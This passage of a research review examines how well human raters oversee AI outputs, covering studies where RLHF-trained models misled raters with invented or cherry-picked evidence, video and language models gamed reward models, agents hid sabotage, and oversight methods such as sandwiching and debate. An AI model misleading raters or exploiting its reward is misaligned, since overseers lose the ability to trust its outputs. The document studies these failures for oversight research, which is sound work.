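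In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, using their own test cases if they wished. The researchers took the correct answers from people who had worked without a time limit.

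The experiments with questions used two reward models. One had learned from judgements of similar answers, and the other from general preferences on the website now called Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs approved |
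|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

After training, the models' outputs were correct hardly more often, but people approved more of them. Wen and colleagues call the last column the false positive rate because they count approval as a positive answer. It is the share of faults that people missed, and it rose by 24.1 points on the questions with the task-specific reward.

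The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, passed the tests that people wrote, and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Filtering could explain why common errors became rarer, but inventing evidence looks more like something the models learned to do to win approval.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of this result. In the code, they found that the reward models scored answers without seeing the story. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the story, which they estimate was too little to determine the right answer in almost nine out of ten cases. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to be persuasive instead. The code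 also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

They then repeated the question-answering training with the general reward, using the full stories, a newer language model, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose to over 70 per cent, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text explains only part of the original result.

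The original team replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, since people short of time cannot check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, and they corrected only one of the three experiments. The 24.1-point and 18.3-point increases come from the other two. Those figures still describe how often people approved wrong outputs from these particular models, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training would have the same effect.

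The dispute also suggests that training on ratings can fail even when the code has no bugs. A reward that contains information about correctness can teach a model to be correct, as it did in the repaired experiment, but ratings contain no such information about faults that raters don't see.

### Video models that learned to move less

As a side effect, preference training teaches video models to produce less motion. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) explain in *DenseDPO* that annotators often have to choose between a clean clip in which almost nothing moves and a livelier one with distorted limbs or flickering, and that they tend to choose the clean one.

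To measure this, the researchers generated two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts and asked people which they preferred. Removing ties left about 10,000 pairs, which they used for direct preference optimisation. They then made a second set of pairs, in which both clips had similar motion, by partly covering a real video with random noise and having the model fill in the details twice. In a third version, people compared the matched clips second by second. The table gives the results on 128 prompts that call for difficult motion, scored by an automated judge.

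| | Before training | Ordinary pairs | Matched pairs | Matched pairs, second by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of motion | 0.680 | 0.535 | 0.652 | 0.680 |
| Visual quality | 0.192 | 0.371 | 0.341 | 0.376 |
| Consistency over time | 0.354 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.632 |
| Match to the prompt | 0.770 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.863 |

Training on ordinary pairs improved everything except motion. On a second set of 419 prompts, another measure of motion fell from 83.7 to 72.6. Training on matched pairs brought almost the same improvements with little or no loss of motion, so the model did not improve only by producing nearly still clips, which are easy to keep consistent. The loss of motion therefore came mostly from the pairs that annotators were given to compare.

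People don't seem to dislike motion itself. In *Frozen by the Mean* (2026), ten people compared 40 pairs of clips, where one clip in each pair was made with a method that adds motion. They preferred the clip with added motion between 67 and 78 per cent of the time, depending on the video model. They clearly found its motion more natural for only one of the three models, so people can prefer a clip with more motion even when they don't clearly find that motion more natural.

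In their survey, Li and colleagues list "conservative motion" as a common result of preference-based training. This is good evidence that such training steers a model away from errors people see, but much weaker evidence that hard-to-see violations build up, because a clip in which little happens has fewer chances to break any physical law. None of these studies counted the violations that raters missed. A direct test would compare clips with equal amounts of motion from before and after preference training, and measure shadows and falling objects rather than rely on anyone's impression.

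### Models that exploit an automated judge

A model can also exploit weaknesses in an automated judge that people do not share. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a video model against a fixed reward model. Over 1,000 training steps, the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of motion fell from 68.1 to 27.8 and picture quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. The reward model scored generated clips somewhat above real ones at the start (0.67 against 0.55), and the gap about doubled during training. In a run without a safeguard that tied the model to real video, the clips began to blur after about 15 steps and had collapsed by step 100. The reward model kept scoring them highly, although a person would have noticed the failure.

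Su and colleagues explain that the video model's clips had moved away from the kind the reward model was trained on. They therefore kept retraining the reward model on the video model's latest output, along with good and bad examples of real video. In one run with retraining alone, motion still fell to 16.7 by step 450. When they also kept the generated clips close to good real ones, motion reached 86.7, although picture quality remained below its starting value. *CoRe* updates the reward model without new human ratings during training, so it does not correct anything that the people who chose the original examples missed.

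Replacing ratings with physical measurements does not automatically solve the problem either, because a model can score well on an accurate but incomplete measurement by avoiding difficult motion. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) describes a reward for motion with constant acceleration, as in free fall. An object that doesn't move has a constant acceleration of zero, so the model reduced its error by freezing the motion. A second reward, for conserving mass, prevented this. In *PhysRVG* (2026), a reward for following the correct path led a model to favour straight-line motion and avoid complicated collisions, until the researchers gave more weight to the frames around each impact.

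Models trained on approval do not always learn to exploit their raters. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) describes language models that learned to write programs for animations. Three automated judges answered between 4 and 12 questions about each animation, and the majority decided the reward. People agreed with the judges 88.2 per cent of the time before this stage of training and 88.7 per cent afterwards. Agreement should have fallen if the models had learned to fool only the judges, but it would have stayed high if they had learned to make errors that people missed too.

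## How far the lesson carries to overseeing outputs nobody can verify

The failures of video raters matter beyond video only if people who judge code, research or advice fail in similar ways. The case for expecting this runs as follows:

1. People are unusually well equipped to judge physical events.
2. They still miss identifiable kinds of violation.
3. People who evaluate code, science or advice lack even that equipment.
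4. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that an output is correct.

A simple ratio shows how weak. Approval is informative if sound items receive it more often than faulty ones, so

strength of approval = (1 − F) / (1 − H)

where H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. Multiplying the odds that an item is sound by this ratio gives the odds after approval, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. For the volunteers in the first shadow experiment the ratio was 0.75/0.54, or 1.4. For the panels of three that judged *IntPhys 2* it was about 24, if their errors fell equally on possible and impossible clips. When half of all items are sound, approval raises the chance that an item is sound to 58 per cent for the shadows and 96 per cent for the clips.

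### Are other evaluators worse equipped?

People are good at telling whether a solid object has vanished but bad at judging shadows and rolling wheels, even though they see both every day. Feedback may explain the difference. People discover that they misjudged a falling cup when they fail to catch it, but they never find out that they misjudged a shadow. If feedback matters more than exposure, a programmer whose faulty programs crash may judge code better than anyone judges shadows. We therefore can't simply assume that everyday perception is more reliable than a skill learned later in life.

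The evidence that people miss specific kinds of violation is stronger, because the experiments on shadows, hidden jumps and changing gravity all used items whose correct answers the researchers knew.

Whether other evaluators are worse equipped depends on the task. In *Confirmation bias*, 192 people chose between two answers to questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Without help, they were right 55 per cent of the time. If they had approved whichever answer they chose, their approval would have had a strength of only 1.2 (55/45). But the researchers had picked questions they expected non-specialists to find hard.

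*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider range of accuracy. A majority vote of lay people was right on 44 per cent of difficult science questions, compared with 68 per cent for an AI model. On conversations in which an AI might be pursuing a hidden aim, the vote was right 83 per cent of the time and the model 82 per cent. People recognised manipulation that resembled tricks they knew from ordinary life. So the third premise holds for specialist knowledge, but not for everything an overseer has to judge.

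### Tests, time and tools

One objection is that a programmer can run code and a computer can check a formal proof, while someone rating a video can only watch it. This is a good reason to trust a checked proof more than an approved video. The person reading the proof only has to judge whether the formal statement is the one they wanted.

Running code gives less certainty, because a test covers only the cases someone thought of. In the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, faulty programs passed the tests people wrote. Finding and repairing the fault is harder still. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) reports that experienced programmers spent at least 68 minutes on AI-written programs and fully repaired only 56.7 per cent of them.

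Video can be checked too, since an analyst can draw lines through shadows or measure how an object falls. The lesson from video raters therefore applies to judgments based on impressions rather than checks. Some important questions have no available check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another is scheming. A mistake here could invalidate a whole safety assessment, and running a program would not reveal it.

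Another objection is that experts, unlike video raters who only glance, reason for hours with good tools. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. Expert users reviewed court files with an AI assistant that cited the documents behind its recommendations. On legal requirements that required a lot of searching, the assistant cut their errors by up to 62 per cent and their time by up to 34 per cent.

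Time and tools were much less help to the 106 freelancers in the second experiment in *Confirmation bias*. They saw an AI model's answer to each of 48 questions, knew that such answers were usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They got 74 per cent right, but would have got 75 per cent by accepting every answer. Their research also made them more confident in the model's wrong answers. A list of AI-written research questions didn't help (73 per cent).

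The court reviewers could compare a claim with the page it cited, while the freelancers often had to judge legal or medical material they didn't fully understand. Extra time seems to help people who can recognise the decisive evidence when they reach it. This is a reason to trust specialists more than lay raters, and to trust both more when the evidence is easy to check.

### Shared errors outside perception

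A rater who takes a quick look at a clip can miss a brief event because it ends before they notice it, or miss a change because a cut hides it. These particular causes don't apply to reading an argument, because the text stays on the page.

The pattern of shared errors seems to carry over. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people, who could use the web, to check sentences written by an AI model. Individual ratings were correct 75.1 per cent of the time, and the most common rating for each sentence was correct 80.6 per cent of the time. If the raters had made their mistakes independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90 per cent of the time, so some sentences must have misled many people at once. The rule for ties could explain part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it, because there were about 5.5 ratings per sentence.

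A further objection is that the most important errors may be gross ones, which people catch. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that panels of three lay people without AI help correctly judged 89.7 per cent of detailed unsafe plans for an AI agent. If most serious harm is this easy to spot, ordinary raters are a useful safeguard even though they miss subtler faults.

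The objection works for harms that are visible in the output, but a dangerous error can be hard to see. Xu and colleagues also tested people on records of AI agents at work, some of which contained sabotage. A majority vote was right only 42 per cent of the time. People spotted signs resembling everyday fraud, while the AI model was better at finding sabotage buried in routine operations. Generated video has hidden errors too, such as the tea that was thin when it should have been thick.

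### Sandwiching

It is hard to study oversight of AI systems that outperform every expert, because nobody can check the results. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a workaround called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge how well that group did.

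For example, people with no medical training might try to get a language model to give only sound health advice, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. Doctors would grade the advice at the end. The researchers could then improve the method and try again, until non-experts succeed at the first attempt on new tasks.

Cotra hopes that a method that works for people at several levels of ability will keep working when the model surpasses the best experts. This is an extrapolation, and Cotra acknowledges that the work would not directly address a model that behaves well only during tests. One commenter on the proposal compared the problem to a business owner who doesn't know the law and needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. Centuries of practice have not produced a good general solution to that problem.

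Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One set of questions came from specialist exams, and the other was about stories of about 5,000 words, which people had only five minutes to consult. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

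| | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

A natural measure of success is the share of the gap between non-experts and experts that the help closes:

(assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

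By this measure, people closed 55 per cent of the gap on the exam questions and 63 per cent on the stories. Accepting the model's answers would have closed 26 and 41 per cent, so the people added something of their own.

What the participants added is less clear. The results come from four people on each task, after the researchers excluded a fifth who scored very highly without help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which real overseers cannot do. The reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* found that people did worse on exam questions when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy stops helping once the model can answer every question the person can.

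The first experiment in *Confirmation bias* asked people questions on which they had little knowledge to add. After talking to the model, they were right 71 per cent of the time, below the 75 per cent they would have scored by always accepting its direct answer (p = 0.007). An oversight method therefore has to do better than both people working alone and people who always accept the model's answer.

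### A sandwich test for physical plausibility

Physical events suit this design, because a simulator can supply the answer key. Researchers could set up the test as follows:

| Part of the sandwich | Physical-plausibility version |
|---|---|
| Non-experts | Ordinary raters, who may not take measurements themselves |
| Capable but unreliable model | An aid that finds suspected faults, measures motion or argues about a clip |
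| Hidden answer key | The simulator's record of which clip in each matched pair contains a violation |
| Success | Higher J than raters alone and the aid alone, for each type of violation |

Sandwiching requires an aid that is better than the raters. General AI models would not have met this requirement in *Physion-Eval*. Milkey and colleagues also found that many of these models performed near chance when asked directly whether a video was physically plausible, though more targeted questions improved the results of eight out of ten. Software that measures long falls is a better candidate, at least for errors in gravity.

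Zhang and colleagues have already collected judgements from untrained viewers and detailed annotations from specialists, so their videos are a convenient place to start. But the specialists also judged the videos by eye, so their annotations can't be the only answer key.

Raters would be randomly assigned to work alone, see the aid's verdict, or see only the time and place of a suspected fault. Another group could read arguments for and against the clip being physically possible. Every group would judge the same mix of clips, including some where the aid wrongly reports a fault and some where it misses one. Nobody in contact with the raters should know the correct answers.

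The clips the aid gets wrong matter most, because they show whether people are overseeing it or just following it. If the aid is right on 80 per cent of 300 clips, there are only 60 such clips. A rater group's accuracy on those 60 would have a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points, even if the group answered every one.

Raters should also say whether they can see the flaw the aid points out, because if they can't, they can only trust the aid or ignore it. *VidGuard-R1* (2025) describes a model that explains why a video looks generated. People gave its explanations low scores mainly when it pointed to texture flaws they could hardly see.

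*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) raises a similar problem with AI judges. If someone edits a picture so that the right answer changes, but the judge's verdict stays the same, the judge may have ignored the picture or may have failed to perceive the edit. Asking human raters what they saw would help separate these explanations.

### What debate has achieved

In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people under several procedures, on scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well. About half started with a false general belief about their topic.

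People who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct (p = 0.028). People who questioned a single AI adviser, assigned to defend either the right or the wrong answer, went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The debate result is encouraging, but more than half of the gain only brought people up to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Judging by the percentages, 92 people read these debates, so the 57.6 per cent figure has a margin of error of about ten points. The gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

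Combining judgements helped more. When the researchers weighted people's votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Discussing the debate in a group added nothing. Weaker AI models in the human role had mixed results, and some became less accurate.

Debate also worked better than a single adviser in an earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). It made people about 10 per cent more accurate at judging claims about COVID-19, but the benefit was 15.2 per cent for people with mainstream views and only 4.7 per cent for sceptics. If the same holds for physics, debate would be least helpful to the raters who need it most, those who start with a false belief about how things move.

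Debaters can also win by how they present their case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI-written debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical manipulation would probably have a smaller effect, but a system trained to win debates would also keep the ones that worked.

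### Critique, evidence and smaller questions

AI can also help by criticizing the outputs people are judging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. A test of AI critiques on video would therefore have to count false alarms as well as hits.

How an aid presents its findings makes a large difference. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, the AI model alone was right 87.7 per cent of the time. The researchers sent people only the sentences on which the model was unsure. People were right on 71.3 per cent of these and the model on 60.5 per cent, so combined accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent. It reached 91.3 per cent when people also saw the model's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict. Showing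 people the model's labels, explanations and confidence made them rely on it too much. As people gained practice, the benefit of seeing evidence disappeared and the more leading forms of help began to do harm.

Other experiments show why average accuracy is a poor guide to whether people can correct a model:

| Study | Help given | Accuracy on all items tested | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
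| Shi, Christ and colleagues | Three possible answers with reasons | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Shi, Christ and colleagues | Task split into smaller questions | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Two likely answers with reasons | 28.4% → 38.3% | up 5.3 points, possibly by chance |

Shi, Christ and colleagues report figures for 3,957 items, while Xu and colleagues report figures only for items on which the AI was unsure. In the larger study, help barely changed people's overall accuracy, but those who had it corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Help also lowered accuracy on the detailed unsafe plans from 89.7 per cent to between 81 and 85 per cent. The researchers caution that this was not a strict experimental comparison, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

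In the same study, the AI alone had an accuracy of 65.3 per cent. Choosing the human panel's answer whenever only the panel was right would have raised this to 78.0 per cent. That requires knowing when to trust the panel, and the methods the researchers tried for choosing between the answers gained almost nothing on average.

Splitting a task into smaller questions works when the questions cover what matters. In the programming study, splitting the task raised the share of programs that non-experts fully repaired from 30.0 to 63.3 per cent, slightly above the rate for experts who worked without it. Xu and colleagues found a gain of 25 points on questions about long stories, no change on detecting deception, and a loss of 41.7 points on difficult science questions. The loss is a rough figure because it comes from about 15 questions at most.

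Deception detection failed because the model divided each conversation by subject, such as gardening advice, so none of the smaller questions was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Checklists for video can also miss a problem that none of their items covers.

### The missing visual experiment

A few experiments have applied these methods to pictures or video, but none asked people to judge whether an event was physically possible. *AI safety via debate* (2018), the original proposal, included a game in which two programs argued for different readings of a handwritten digit by revealing one pixel of the image at a time. The judge, also a program, was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 per cent with six pixels from a debate. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) had two AI models that could see a picture argue before a third model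 that could not, which produced better answers than either of the two could give alone.

The closest test with people concerns deepfakes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses judgements of 54 videos, half of them fake. People gave an answer, saw the estimate of a model that was 78 per cent accurate, and could then change their answer. According to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), earlier work found that people and detection software make different mistakes and that combining them can improve group accuracy. This is promising for spotting physically impossible events, but a model that recognises fake faces may be unable to judge whether a cup falls realistically.

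Feedback without an aid also has limits. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) found that people judged deepfakes somewhat better after learning the answer for each item, but many repeated old mistakes or made new ones. The paper proposes software that highlights suspicious evidence, but leaves testing whether it helps to future experiments.

### Results that would settle the comparison

The most direct evidence would come from planting known faults in code, research papers and advice, as in a test with seeded clips. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested AI reviewers on papers with planted errors. The best model caught 71.6 per cent of the errors, and several models together caught 83.3 per cent. Giving the same papers to human reviewers would produce a hit rate to compare with those of video raters.

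The lesson would carry over if reviewers missed particular types of fault that researchers had predicted, and if adding reviewers did little to help. The case would be stronger if the same kinds of help worked for both physical events and outputs nobody can verify. For example, showing raters where to look might help more than showing them a verdict, just as evidence helped more than labels in fact-checking. Researchers could then test oversight methods cheaply on physical events, where they know the answers, before using them on tasks where they don't.

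Several results would count against applying the lesson here. Specialists with normal time and tools might catch nearly all the planted faults, including those with no obvious signs. Reviewers might miss different faults from one another, so that a vote of five removed most of the errors. The faults they missed might also do little harm. Finally, an aid that helped people notice impossible shadows might not help them find bugs, in which case its success on video would be a poor reason to trust the aid with code.
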